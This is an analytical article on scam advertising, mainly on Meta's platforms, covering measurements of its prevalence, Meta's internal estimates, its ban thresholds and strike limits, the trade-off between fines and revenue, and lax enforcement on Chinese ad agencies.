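Scammers use AI-generated material. *Grandma got her gun* (2026), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies extremism and online manipulation, identified more than 20 Facebook and Instagram pages behind over $3.1 million of ads for concealed-carry gun permits. Most promoted a national permit that does not exist. The ads often targeted older people and veterans, and some used AI-generated images and cloned voices to impersonate police officers, celebrities and politicians. The European Commission's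 *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (December 2026) also described scam ads that used AI-generated or manipulated content to make it look as if public figures had profited from an investment.

Scammers can make AI-generated pictures and voices with many tools, so Meta could still receive scam ads that use them even if it denied suspicious advertisers access to its Advantage+ ad tools. But scammers depend on Meta's platform to test their ads on its users and find the people most likely to respond.

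## How much advertising is fraudulent, and does it win more than its share?

The shoe auction shows how a fraudster can win a slot, but not how often real fraudsters do. Measurements of real platforms address three separate questions: what share of impressions goes to fraud, what share of revenue comes from it, and how often fraudsters beat honest rivals. If a platform runs 1,000 auctions and fraudulent advertisers win 30 of them, paying twice the usual price, fraud makes up 3% of impressions (its prevalence) and nearly 6% of revenue. The fraudsters' win rate can't be worked out from either share, because it also depends on how many auctions they entered. It would be 50% if they entered 60 auctions and 3% if they entered all 1,000.

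### Early tests of search ads

Edelman used SiteAdvisor's automated tests to check search ads as well as sites with trust seals. In January 2006, he ran 1,397 popular searches on five search engines and collected up to 50 ads and 50 unpaid results for each. SiteAdvisor's software had visited the sites, entered a new email address in each web form to see how much junk mail followed, and installed any downloads on a virtual computer to look for spyware.

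| Share of sites that were untrustworthy | Unpaid results | All ads | First ad on the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 3.0% | 5.9% | 4.4% |
| Yahoo | 1.6% | 5.4% | 6.4% |
| MSN | 2.5% | 6.0% | 6.2% |
| AOL | 2.8% | 7.2% | 6.9% |
| Ask | 3.1% | 8.2% | 8.0% |

The ads were roughly two to three and a half times as likely as the unpaid results to lead to an untrustworthy site. Edelman's explanation is that unpaid rankings depend partly on links from other websites, which bad sites struggle to get, whereas anyone with money can buy an ad. A site that cheated no one could still fail the tests by sending hundreds of emails a week, so these figures are not fraud rates.

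If untrustworthy advertisers usually outbid the others, they should be most common in first place. On Yahoo they were slightly more common there than among ads in general, and on Google they were less common. Google weighted bids by clicks in 2006 and Yahoo did not, so this is what one would expect if the weighting helped keep untrustworthy ads out of first place. But each search engine had at most 1,397 first-place ads, so a difference of one percentage point is at most 14 ads.

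Animesh and colleagues found that sellers with less web traffic, their measure of lower quality, bid more for goods that are hard to judge before buying. They studied 60 days of bids by the 20 highest-ranked advertisers for each of 36 products on Overture, Yahoo's search-ad company. The hard-to-judge goods ranged from flowers and car insurance to therapy and legal services, which buyers may never be able to judge. For books, televisions and other goods that buyers can judge in advance, the sellers with the busiest websites bid the most. Overture ranked ads by bid alone, so the less popular sellers of hard-to-judge goods tended to appear higher on the page. But the researchers acknowledge that a site with few visitors may simply be new, so the result doesn't show that fraudulent sellers ranked higher.

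### Two years inside Bing

DeBlasio and colleagues could see far more in Bing's records of accounts, ads, clicks and shutdowns. For most of the two years they studied, more than a third of the accounts opened each day turned out to be fraudulent, rising to more than half near the end.

Bing closed the median fraudulent account less than a day after it was opened, and it closed 35% of fraudulent accounts before they had shown an ad. It closed most of the others less than eight hours after they posted their first ad.

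As a result, fraud made up a much smaller share of what people saw than of new accounts. In most countries, well under 2% of searches produced a fraudulent ad. On a typical day, fraudulent advertisers received about 1% of ad clicks, although in Brazil they received close to 6%. Fraudulent ads still drew tens of millions of clicks a month and cost Microsoft more than $10 million a month. Fraudulent activity fell by almost half over the two years.

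The top 10% of fraudulent advertisers received more than 95% of the clicks on fraudulent ads. In one quarter, only 14 fraudulent advertisers spent more than $100,000, and 11 of those sold technical support.

Fraudsters also concentrated in a few lucrative product areas, where they mostly competed with each other. The median honest advertiser had a fraudulent ad beside its own less than 0.6% of the time, while the median fraudster had another fraudster's ad beside its own more than 90% of the time. Fraudsters paid about twice as much per click when they competed with each other, as we would expect from the shoe auction.

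Apart from the biggest spenders, fraudsters on Bing did not bid unusually high. Only 17% of all fraudsters bid above Bing's default on both of the narrower types of keyword match, about half the proportion among honest advertisers. Most also had slightly lower click rates than honest advertisers, while the biggest spenders had slightly higher ones. F, the fake shoe shop, is much more like these few successful fraudsters than like the typical one.

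Honest advertisers did worse when they appeared beside a fraudulent ad. Their median chance of winning the top position was about 10% with fraud on the page, compared with about 20% without it. In the product areas that fraudsters favoured, honest advertisers with many clicks paid about 30% more per click, and their median click rate fell by half. A randomly chosen honest advertiser in those areas paid less than 5% more per click.

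Fraud may not have caused all of these differences. Fraudsters choose profitable keywords, and honest advertisers may compete hardest for the same ones. An advertiser could then pay more and rank lower on those pages even if Bing removed every fraudster.

DeBlasio and colleagues concluded that Bing had contained fraud, leaving it "a relatively benign nuisance" for most advertisers. This suggests that an auction designed to raise revenue won't inevitably fill up with fraud. But Bing contained the fraud by closing accounts, not through the auction. If it had left every account open, more than a third of its new advertisers would have been fraudulent.

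The conclusion also concerns harm to advertisers and Bing, and the study did not measure victims' losses. The researchers thought the true amount of fraudulent activity could be at least double what they counted. They used data at least six months old to give Bing time to catch more fraud.

The fraud count also depends on Bing's rules, since more of the same behaviour counted as fraud each time Bing tightened them. Before Bing banned ads for third-party technical support, it prohibited such sellers only from falsely suggesting a link to another company. A seller could charge hundreds of dollars for a useless phone call without breaking that rule.

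### Meta's internal estimates

Meta has not published a study like the one on Bing, but Jeff Horwitz of Reuters found internal documents containing estimates by its staff. In late 2024, they projected that 10.1% of that year's revenue, about $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. This category is broader than fraud because it includes illegal casinos and banned medical products, and some of those advertisers may deliver what they promise.

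A narrower estimate covers "higher risk" scam ads, which show clear signs of fraud. According to a document from December 2024, Meta showed people 15 billion of these a day. According to another document, they brought in about $7 billion a year, which is roughly 4% of Meta's 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion.

Andy Stone, Meta's spokesman, told Reuters that the 10.1% estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads. He said Meta had later found the true share to be lower, but he declined to give a new figure. Meta also told the technology newsletter Platformer that fraud accounts for less than 10% of its revenue (*Meta has a scam problem*).

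Stone's objection is plausible. He said that staff made the estimate to check Meta's planned spending on enforcement, and a team planning a budget might well count anything suspicious. But "less than 10%" could mean 9% or 2%, and only Meta knows the actual figure. In the Reuters account, Stone disputes the 10.1% figure but offers no correction to the $7 billion.

The estimates could also be too low. Police in Singapore gave Meta 146 examples of scams aimed at people there, and Meta's staff found that only 23% broke the company's rules. The rest included offers of fake concert tickets and of 80% off a designer brand. An estimate that counts only violations of Meta's rules would miss ads like these.

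A worldwide average also does not show large differences between groups of advertisers. Meta calculated, for example, that about 19% of its revenue from ads sold to Chinese companies came from scams and other banned content.

### What victims report losing

Loss statistics are based on reports from victims rather than on ads. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) collects such reports from people who have lost money to fraud. Its *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher* (2026) gives $2.1 billion in reported losses for 2025 from scams that began on social media, up from $261 million in 2020. The 2025 total would have been higher if the FTC had not stopped collecting reports during that year's government shutdown.

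About $794 million of the losses began on Facebook, $425 million on WhatsApp and $234 million on Instagram, according to Security Boulevard's *U.S. Consumers Lost $2.1 Billion in Social Media Scams in 2025* (2026). Meta owns all three, so its services account for roughly 70% of the total.

Many of these scams did not involve a paid ad. Some were romance scams that began with a message, and others were appeals for money from hacked accounts. More than 40% of people who lost money to a social media scam said it started when they ordered something they had seen in an ad. But investment scams caused more than half of the losses. These often began with an ad, but some began with an ordinary post or a WhatsApp group.

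Most victims never report a loss. The FTC cites a study in which 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. Dividing the $2.1 billion in reported losses by 4.8% gives about $44 billion, which is probably too high because someone who has lost their savings is more likely to complain than someone who has lost $30.

Britain's Payment Systems Regulator collected data from 14 of the largest banking groups on scams in which the victim sends the criminal a bank transfer. In 2023, Meta's platforms featured in 54% of cases but only 18% of losses, or £62.7 million. Reuters reported the 54% as a share of losses, which is three times the correct figure.

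By these numbers, the average case involving Meta cost the victim about £525, compared with about £2,800 for other cases. The difference probably reflects the kinds of scam involved. The PSR's *Unmasking How Fraudsters Target UK Consumers In The Digital Age* (2024) attributes £80.3 million of losses to investment scams, of which £11.6 million involved Meta and £18.4 million involved phone and text services. The Meta figures include Facebook Marketplace, where people can list goods for free, but exclude anyone who paid a fake shop by card.

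Newer British figures show a higher total. Losses from such transfers rose by 19% in a year to £576.4 million, according to the industry body UK Finance (Seers, *Britain's banks see fraud cases spike after refund rules take effect*).

Victims' losses provide a rough check on Meta's estimates, though they can't show what share of ads are fraudulent. Fraudsters who pay for their own ads can't spend more on them for long than they take from victims. If they pay Meta $7 billion a year, their victims worldwide must lose at least that much. Americans reported losing about $1.5 billion to scams that began on Meta's services, whether or not the scams involved ads. Since most victims don't report their losses and most of Meta's users live outside the United States, the two figures are compatible.

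### Counting ads from outside

EU law requires large platforms to keep public libraries of the ads they show, so outsiders can count scam ads. The largest recent count comes from Gen, a company that sells security software. In *The Scam Ad Machine*, Corrons, Karabeyli and colleagues (2026) collected 14.57 million English-language ads that Meta had shown in the EU and Britain over 23 days. They checked where each ad led and classed 4.51 million, or 31%, as scams, phishing or malware.

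This figure, which also made headlines, is a share of ads rather than impressions. The scam ads received 304 million of the 10.76 billion impressions, or 2.8%. The average scam ad had about 67 impressions, compared with about 1,040 for all other ads. Fraudsters can make many copies of an ad at almost no cost, so the number of ads is a poor measure of what people see. Ten advertisers placed 56% of the scam ads, but those ads received only 19% of the scam impressions.

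The 2.8% figure is close to the 1.8% of Facebook ads that Ali and colleagues classed as deceptive. The agreement is encouraging, although Corrons and colleagues covered English-language ads in Europe in 2026, while Ali and colleagues covered 132 Americans in 2021 and 2022. Corrons and colleagues also relied on automated classification and do not report how often it was wrong, and Gen sells protection against the threats it was counting. According to *Meta scam ads*, from Gen's brand Norton, nobody can repeat the count for the United States because Meta does not disclose the same data for American ads.

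Ads can also disappear before anyone counts them. *Analysis of the online advertising fraud ecosystem on Meta platforms*, a study of eight types of fraud by the Austrian media regulator KommAustria, reports that Meta had already removed 62.4% of the fraudulent ads by the time researchers collected the data. Many ran for only a few days or hours, while new ones kept appearing. An ad library that shows only today's ads would therefore make the problem look smaller than it was over the month.

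Adding up how many people saw each ad has the opposite effect. Debunk.org, a Lithuanian group that reports illegal content to platforms under EU law, estimated that Meta removed 5.9 million ads in 2025 after its reports. SecurityBrief UK's *Meta removes nearly 6m scam ads after DSA reports* (2026) gives their combined reach in the EU as 2.34 billion, about five times the EU's population. The library estimates how many accounts saw each ad, so someone who saw ten of the ads counts ten times in the total. Debunk.org cautioned against adding up these figures.

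Platforms' own removal counts are harder still to interpret. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company removed more than 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. The 92% covers only the ads that Meta removed, so it would be the same if Meta had missed another 159 million. An ad that nobody has reported may also have already cheated people.

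### Is Meta worse than Google and TikTok?

Platformer notes that no platform publishes the prevalence of scams in a form that allows a direct comparison. A platform may remove more scam ads because it is better at finding them or because it attracts more of them, and removal totals don't show which. Platformer still treats the totals as a sign that Meta is doing worse than its peers, since Google took down 415 million scam ads in 2024, while Meta had removed 134 million by early November 2025.

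Researchers at Reset Tech searched ad libraries for ads that used unfounded medical claims to sell 390 health supplements in the EU between 2023 and 2026. They found more than 350,000 on Facebook and 2,073 on Google, according to EMARKETER's *Bogus health ads surge across Facebook, hitting EU users*. Part of this gap may come from the libraries themselves. Meta's lets anyone search the text of ads for a phrase such as "guaranteed profit", while Google's makes such searches much harder, so people looking for scams would find more of them on Facebook even if they were equally common on both platforms.

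Google's search ads also include some fraud. In *Exploring Malvertising Driven by Brand Impersonation in Search Engine Ads*, Dekker (2025) searched Google for 605 brands, combined with words such as "login" and "support", and collected about 52,000 ads over 24 days. Automated checks flagged 7.9% of them as abusive. In nine out of ten of these, the advertiser was collecting a commission by sending people to the brand's real website, which cheats the brand but usually not the shopper. Only 84 ads, or 0.16% of the total, led to domains that security services had marked as malicious. The true figure is probably higher, because these services may not have marked new scam sites yet. Dekker also chose searches that impersonators were likely to target, so the results don't apply to Google's ads in general.

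Fraudsters' own opinions may be more informative. In April 2025, Meta's staff reviewed scammers' online forums and concluded that it was easier to advertise scams on Meta than on Google. Consultants Meta hired to study its Chinese ad business heard that TikTok was stricter and that Google required thorough identity checks. Meta had no obvious reason to exaggerate its own weaknesses in internal documents. But these are judgements about how easy it is to place a scam ad, not counts of the scams on each platform.

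Official statistics from Singapore support the same conclusion. In February 2024, police there reported that more than 90% of victims of social media fraud had met the scammer on Facebook or Instagram. This may be partly because so many people use those platforms.

BEUC's *Sponsored by Scammers* (2026) describes a 13-country investigation in which consumer groups found financial scams on all three companies' platforms between December 2025 and March 2026. The groups reported nearly 900 suspect ads, and the platforms took down 27% of them, according to EMARKETER's *Scam ads rampant on major platforms despite EU crackdown*. The takedown rate measures how platforms respond to complaints. Because the groups went looking for suspicious ads, their findings can't be used to estimate how common scams are.

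### When the platform knows what people search for

Another weakness of ad libraries is that the platform can learn how people use them. In 2024, Japanese regulators were searching Meta's Ad Library for scams, and Meta feared that Japan would require it to verify every advertiser. According to internal documents that Horwitz reviewed, staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan most often used to find scam ads. They then ran those searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent, both from the library and from Meta's platforms.

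Within a few months, the searches found fewer than 100 scam ads in a week and none on the last four days. A prominent Japanese legislator told a local news outlet that fraudulent ads were already decreasing. Meta's staff described the aim as making problem content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". They later built lists of likely search terms for other countries.

Stone said there was nothing misleading about this. Meta was removing the ads from its platforms as well as from the library, and he argued that fewer scam ads in the library means fewer on the platform. Sandeep Abraham, who investigated fraud at Meta until 2023, called the practice "regulatory theater".

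Stone is right that the deletions protected people from those ads, but they also made the searches useless for measuring how many scam ads remained. Suppose 10,000 scam ads are running and 1,000 of them contain words that regulators search for. If staff delete those 1,000, the number of scam ads falls by only 10%, but regulators find none. A regulator who searched for randomly chosen words, and kept them secret, would see a fall of about 10%.

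Meta also changed the library in two ways. Searches now show only active ads by default, which hides scams that Meta has already removed. And when an ad comes up in a new search, Meta's systems check it again for violations. That is a sensible way to catch scams, but it means that ads researchers look at are checked more than other ads. Someone who repeats a search a week later may find fewer scams even if nothing has changed elsewhere on the platform.

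Corrons and colleagues avoided part of this problem by collecting every English-language ad they could instead of searching for suspicious words. Ali and colleagues avoided it entirely, because their participants' browsers recorded the ads people saw.

### Do scam ads win more auctions?

Scam ads could win auctions more often than other ads and still have the low impression counts in Gen's figures, where the average scam ad had about one-fifteenth as many impressions as the average for other ads. An ad's total depends on how long it runs as well as how often it wins. Suppose a scam ad enters 1,000 auctions an hour, wins half of them and lasts eight hours before the platform removes it. It gets 4,000 impressions. An honest ad that enters as many auctions an hour, wins 5% of them and runs for 30 days gets 36,000, nine times as many. Budgets matter too, since an advertiser with $5 to spend will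 stop early however often it wins.

Meta's estimates can be used to compare the price of scam ads with the average. If 15 billion higher-risk scam ads a day bring in $7 billion a year, Meta earns about $1.28 per 1,000 of them. These ads account for about 4.3% of its revenue, so they would sell at the average price if they also made up 4.3% of the ads it shows. Meta would then be showing about 350 billion ads a day, or 100 for each of the 3.48 billion daily users it reported in 2025. If people see fewer than 100 ads a day on average, scam ads sell for less than the average ad.

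That would count against a simple account in which fraudsters outbid everyone, but it wouldn't refute the mechanism. Scammers may buy many of their impressions in countries where all ads are cheap, or late at night when few honest advertisers are bidding. They could pay less than the worldwide average and still beat the rivals they face. Under the second-price rule, low rival bids also keep the price low, even if the scammers could have paid much more.

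The Bing study comes closest to a direct comparison. When no other fraudster was on the page, fraudulent advertisers were only about 5% more likely than honest ones to get the top position, and this was after Bing had removed most fraudsters. DeBlasio and colleagues left out ads that entered an auction but never appeared, so an advertiser that lost nine auctions and came top in the tenth would look the same in their figures as one that entered a single auction and won it.

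To measure the win rate properly, a platform would have to keep the losing bids, wait some months to find out which advertisers were fraudulent, and then compare fraudulent and honest ads that competed for the same viewers. Outside researchers can't do this with an ad library, because it contains only the ads that won.

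## Why do platforms keep selling ads to advertisers they suspect?

A platform can act against an advertiser it has reason to suspect, even if it doesn't know how often fraudsters win auctions. Whether Meta's 95% threshold for a ban is sensible depends on the harm from banning honest advertisers, the harm from keeping fraudulent ones, and who bears each.

### The arithmetic of a ban

A platform can ban an honest advertiser by mistake, at a cost of C1, or keep a fraudulent one, at a cost of C2. If the probability of fraud is p, a ban costs (1 − p) × C1 on average, and keeping the advertiser costs p × C2. The ban is cheaper when

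p > C1 ÷ (C1 + C2).

The right-hand side is the ban threshold. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived the general rule for decisions with two kinds of error, and noted that the costs need not be money. If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. It is 95% when C1 is 19 times C2, so if Meta chose its threshold this way, it treated one wrongful ban as being as bad as 19 missed frauds. Meta may have picked a round number, but any threshold implies such a ratio.

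Companies that bear the losses from fraud themselves set a very different threshold for refusing customers. In one of Elkan's examples, a bank decides whether to approve a card payment. If it refuses, it loses $20 when the customer is honest and gains $20 when the customer is a fraudster. If it approves, it earns 2% of an honest payment but loses the full amount of a fraudulent one. For a $1,000 payment, the bank should refuse if the probability of fraud is above about 3.8%.

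An ad platform usually doesn't pay for the fraud its advertisers commit. In the shoe auction, it earns $2 more per 1,000 impressions with F than without. If nothing offset that gain, C2 would be negative and the platform would earn the most by never banning anyone. Meta's threshold is below 100%, which suggests that it expects fraudsters to cost it money, perhaps through lost users, complaints from honest advertisers or fines.

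In 2022, Meta classed scam ads as a "low severity" problem that made for a bad user experience, according to internal documents seen by Reuters. It told staff to concentrate on scammers who impersonated celebrities and major brands, because such scams could upset public figures and advertisers and so reduce revenue. By 2025, however, Meta gave its handling of scams the highest possible risk score in an internal ranking of threats to the business.

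It is less clear how much Meta loses when users are cheated. According to an internal memo described by Rijo (2026) in *Low-quality content never dented Meta's ad numbers, Horwitz tells BBC*, users distrusted the company but kept logging in. But Rob Leathern, who once led Meta's work on advertising integrity, told Fortune that distrust makes advertising less effective for every advertiser (Lazarus, 2025, *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic*). Both can be right, since people may keep using Facebook while becoming less willing to buy from its ads.

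### Can the probabilities be trusted?

The ratio of 19 to 1 also holds only if Meta's scores are calibrated, meaning that 95 of every 100 advertisers with a score of 95% are fraudulent. With the same threshold, the ratio would be 4 to 1 if only 80 were fraudulent and 99 to 1 if 99 were.

Some prediction methods rank cases well but give probabilities that are too close to 0 or 100%. One remedy is to try different thresholds on past cases and choose the one with the lowest total cost. SLDS LMU's *Empirical Thresholding*, a set of lecture slides on machine learning, does this with a collection of German loan applications. The formula gives a threshold of 75%, but the threshold with the lowest total cost on those applications was substantially different. A platform would need to know which of the advertisers it kept were fraudulent to try this on its own records, but many victims never report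 them.

The formula also covers only two options, banning the advertiser or leaving it alone. A penalty bid is a third, and it can raise the ban threshold. Suppose C1 is $1,900 and C2 is $100. If a penalty bid collects an extra $50 from the fraudster and nothing else changes, C2 falls to $50 and the threshold rises from 95% to about 97%.

### Whose losses count?

Victims' losses can change the threshold far more than that. If F buys 100,000 impressions a day for its ad with the false claim, it takes $1,800 a day from victims. If the ad ran for ten days before the platform became certain enough to ban F, victims would lose $18,000. Seller A would make $200 a day from the same number of impressions, so it would lose $6,000 if the platform banned it by mistake and took 30 days to reverse the decision.

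| Losses counted | Wrongful ban (C1) | Missed fraud (C2) | Ban above |
|---|---|---|---|
| The platform's only | $1,900 | $100 | 95% |
| The platform's and the victims' | $1,900 | $18,100 | 9.5% |
| Also A's, if the ban lasts 30 days | $7,900 | $18,100 | 30% |
| Also A's, if the ban destroys a $150,000 business | $151,900 | $18,100 | 89% |

The last row is the reason to be cautious about bans. A small shop that finds most of its customers through Facebook may not survive a ban, and a low threshold would ban many such shops. If a platform banned 1,000 advertisers that each had a 60% chance of being fraudulent, it would remove about 600 fraudsters and 400 honest businesses.

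Meta appears to give a lot of weight to the risk of removing honest advertisers by mistake. Santa Clara County in California sued the company in May 2026, and its *Complaint for Violations of the False Advertising Law* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Meta put avoiding mistaken takedowns ahead of safety. The county presents this as a fault, but whether it is one depends on how many honest businesses a lower threshold would affect and how quickly Meta could restore them. Neither the complaint nor the Reuters investigation gives those numbers.

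The county also alleges that Meta can raise the threshold to smooth its earnings or reach a revenue target. It alleges this "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a party believes but can't yet prove. Meta replied that the lawsuit relies on reporting that "distorts our motives", according to Quartz (2026), and said it would fight the case. In February 2026, Congress's bipartisan Stop Scams Caucus (2026) wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that it was concerned the thresholds had let criminal networks profit at Americans' expense.

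### Eight strikes or five hundred

Meta also counts strikes, which are recorded violations of its rules. According to a 2024 document seen by Reuters, a small advertiser could promote financial fraud and keep its account until Meta had flagged it at least eight times. Some bigger spenders, which Meta called "High Value Accounts", could collect more than 500 strikes without losing their accounts. EMARKETER's *Instagram and Facebook face 'epidemic of scams,' becoming a base for fraud* cites a Wall Street Journal report that puts the limit for financial fraud at 8 to 32 strikes, or 4 to 16 if a Meta employee escalates the case.

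Eight flags can be much stronger evidence than a 95% threshold requires. Suppose that 10% of advertisers are fraudulent and that Meta is five times as likely to flag a fraudster as an honest seller. By Bayes' rule, the probability of fraud is 36% after one flag, 93% after three and almost 99% after four. These figures assume that each flag is independent evidence. If an innocent phrase in an honest seller's ads triggers the filter every time, eight flags are little more evidence of fraud than one.

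A higher strike limit for large accounts also has an innocent explanation. An honest company that runs 100,000 ads would collect 500 strikes if the filter wrongly flagged one ad in 200. But a platform could allow for this by looking at the share of an advertiser's ads that break the rules instead of the number of strikes. Even a high share didn't always lead to a ban. Meta kept Beijing Tengze as a customer after finding that more than half of its ads were deceptive.

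Under the formula, a platform may also have reason to be more lenient with large accounts. Banning an honest advertiser costs the platform more if the advertiser spends more, so C1 rises with account size. If the platform bears little of the cost of fraud, C2 rises much less, and the threshold goes up. But a fraudster that buys 1,000 times as many ads also cheats roughly 1,000 times as many people. If C2 included victims' losses, it would rise along with C1, and large accounts would get little or no extra leniency.

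User complaints didn't always get an advertiser removed. In 2025, a Meta employee began circulating a weekly report on the "Scammiest Scammer", the advertiser with the most scam complaints that week. Reuters checked five accounts named in one report and found two still active more than six months later. Meta removed them after Reuters asked.

### A limit on lost revenue

In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers was not allowed to take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, according to a document from that February. Meta's revenue for those six months was $90 billion, so the limit was about $135 million. The manager in charge wrote, "We have specific revenue guardrails." Stone, Meta's spokesman, told Reuters that the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

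By Meta's own estimate, higher-risk scam ads bring in about $3.5 billion every six months. If Meta lost all the revenue from every ad it removed, the team could remove less than 4% of that amount before reaching its limit on lost revenue. But another advertiser usually takes the slot. In the shoe auction, for example, the platform loses only $2 of the $8 that F was paying when it removes F. At that rate, the team could remove $540 million of scam ads, or about 15%. Reuters doesn't say whether Meta counted the replacement revenue.

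Some evidence supports Stone. In 2025, Meta removed four fraudulent campaigns that had been bringing in $67 million a month. Losing that revenue for two months would have used up almost the whole limit if nobody else had bought the ad slots. So Meta either counted replacement revenue, was willing to go over the limit, or removed the campaigns late enough in the period to lose little.

Revenue that Meta lost by blocking scam ads counted toward the limit just as much as revenue it lost by blocking harmless ads by mistake. This gave the team a reason to avoid mistakes, but it also made the fraudsters who paid Meta the most the hardest to remove within the limit.

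### Fines against revenue

Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion over scam ads, according to one internal document. Another, from November 2024, said that Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from scam ads with "higher legal risk", and that this almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement with regulators. The same document said that Meta's leaders had decided to act only when new regulation was imminent. Stone denied to Reuters that this was company policy.

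Comparing fines with total scam revenue exaggerates what Meta gains from scam ads, because Meta would fill most of the slots with other ads anyway. If Meta paid $1 billion a year in fines, and the fines fell in proportion as it removed scam ads, they would amount to 14 cents per dollar of scam revenue. F pays $8 per 1,000 impressions, so the platform would pay $1.14 in fines for those impressions, less than the $2 it gains by choosing F over A. In this example, the platform would prefer A only if fines exceeded 25 cents per dollar, or $1.75 billion a year.

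Penalties for other conduct have been much larger. In August 2026, a coalition of 47 states announced a consumer-protection settlement with Meta worth up to $17.1 billion (Rhode Island Attorney General, *Attorney General Neronha, coalition announce largest Big Tech settlement in history*, 2026). In October, Rhode Island became the first state to sue Meta over scam ads (Stanciuc, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*, 2026). The state is asking for penalties for each violation, refunds for consumers and Meta's profits from the ads. If a court took all of those profits, the platform would no longer gain by keeping F, however much F paid.

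Meta may also face a fine in Europe. In preliminary findings published in December, the EU said the company had not done enough to curb scam ads (Abdullahi, 2026, *EU Says Meta Failed to Curb Scam Ads on Facebook and Instagram*).

### What happened in China

Meta began enforcing its rules more strictly on Chinese advertisers, then stopped the stricter enforcement. China blocks Facebook and Instagram but lets Chinese companies advertise on them to people abroad. Meta's revenue from these advertisers grew from $7.4 billion in 2022 to $18.4 billion in 2024. The fraud came mostly from small and medium-sized businesses that advertising agencies had recruited, not from the biggest advertisers, the online retailers Shein and Temu.

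In 2024, about 19% of Meta's Chinese revenue came from scams and other banned ads. Meta set up a team that year to deal with the problem, and the share fell by about half.

| | Share of Chinese revenue from banned ads | Meta's policy |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, before the crackdown | 19% | Ordinary enforcement, with a freeze on new agencies since 2023 |
| Second half of 2024 | 9% | Special team with stronger enforcement tools |
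| Mid-2025 | About 16% | Team disbanded, other anti-scam measures shelved |

A document from late 2024 attributes the change of course to an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck", after which Meta asked the team to pause its work and then disbanded it. Reuters could not find out exactly what Zuckerberg had said. In February 2025, managers gave up the goal of bringing Chinese ads up to the standard of ads from elsewhere and aimed instead to keep China's share of global harm steady.

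This record is better evidence than a single before-and-after comparison, because the share fell when enforcement tightened and rose when it loosened. But Meta changed several things at once, so it's unclear how much of the difference was due to the team. Meta also lifted its freeze on new agencies, and Lazarus reports that this let 4,000 smaller ones back in. They brought in $240 million a year, and half of their ads broke the rules. Half of that revenue, $120 million, is less than a tenth of what a rise from 9% to 16% would amount to at 2024 revenue, so the new agencies probably don't explain most of the rise unless they grew quickly. Stone said that Meta restored the freeze in late 2024 because of the misconduct.

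The crackdown was also expensive. Ten percentage points of Chinese revenue is about $900 million every six months, nearly seven times the limit in the February 2025 document. The vetting team could not have repeated the crackdown under that limit unless other advertisers had replaced most of the lost revenue.

Stone said that Meta always meant the team to be temporary and that Zuckerberg did not order it to disband. He said Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere, including China, and that Meta dropped the China goal to concentrate on the most serious harms worldwide. According to Lazarus, Stone also claimed that user reports of scam ads had fallen by well over 50% in 15 months. Reports could fall worldwide while Chinese advertisers got worse, so this doesn't contradict the rise from 9% to 16%. But that rise is hard to reconcile with redoubled efforts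 in China, unless Meta had become better at recognising banned ads.

### The agencies in between

Meta sells most of its Chinese ads through 11 large agencies and pays them a commission of about 10%. A fake shop that spends $100,000 therefore earns its agency about $10,000, the same as an honest shop would. The large agencies also share their accounts with smaller ones, so Meta may not know who is buying the ads.

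Meta gives special protection to ads from the large agencies. When its software flags an ordinary advertiser's ad, it often stops the ad at once. If the ad comes through one of these agencies, Meta keeps showing it until a person has reviewed it, which can take days or never happen. Meta calls this "mistake prevention", but according to an internal document, the delay was "adequate for scammers to accomplish their objectives". Yinolink, one of Meta's official partners, advertised an "80% lower chance of suspension" than other agents offered.

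Pausing a flagged ad during the review would cost an honest seller far less than a ban. A would lose $200 a day, while F's victims lose $1,800 a day if its ad stays up. By the same formula, and counting only those losses, Meta should pause the ad if the probability of fraud is above

$200 ÷ ($200 + $1,800) = 10%.

So even someone who thinks that 95% is the right threshold for a ban can favour a much lower one for a pause.

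Propellerfish, the London consultancy that Meta hired to study its Chinese business, concluded that "Meta's own behaviour and policies" were encouraging systemic corruption in the market. It found that fraudsters could easily buy accounts, disguise their ads with software and use AI to forge identity documents. The Chinese authorities generally left them alone because their victims were abroad. One specialist in running such ads told an undercover consultant that breaking Meta's rules made little difference.

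In early 2025, Meta began cutting the commissions of agencies that brought in too many bad ads. According to Reuters, many agencies don't seem to have changed their tactics. One possible reason is that they can recover the lost commission from the fraudsters. When Jeff Horwitz told agencies that he wanted to run banned ads, they charged him a slightly higher commission. F could easily afford that, since it keeps $10 for every $8 it spends on ads. Leathern suggested a harsher remedy to Lazarus, measuring how often each partner's ads break the rules and dropping the worst partners.

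Meta told Reuters that it had cut ties with some Chinese agencies and had blocked or removed 46 million ads from its Chinese partners in 18 months, usually before anyone saw them. But GatherOne, a large Beijing agency, was still an authorised Meta partner in July 2026, after the Reuters investigation, according to The News International's *Meta ran 7,600 China-linked AI nudify ads, report says* (2026). Horwitz had placed one of his test ads through a GatherOne account. The Tech Transparency Project, a nonprofit, had also traced about 7,600 ads to GatherOne. They were for apps that digitally undress women in photographs, which Meta bans, although such ads aren't necessarily fraudulent. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year*, found that many came from repeat offenders who were easy to identify.

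### Targets that leave out the victims

The auction score has no term for what happens to the buyer, and the targets Meta set for its staff had a similar gap. In October 2024, executives presented Zuckerberg with what they called a moderate approach, focused on countries where Meta feared it would soon be regulated. They then agreed to reduce the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and banned goods from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025, 6% by the end of 2026 and 5.8% in 2027.

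County of Santa Clara objects that Meta could meet such a target by increasing its other revenue, without removing any scam ads. This is true in principle, but growth alone would not have been enough in 2025. Meta's revenue rose from $164.5 billion to about $201 billion that year. If revenue from banned ads had stayed at its 2024 level, its share of total revenue would have fallen to 8.3%, about two-thirds of the way to the target. Meta would have had to remove ads to achieve the rest of the reduction.

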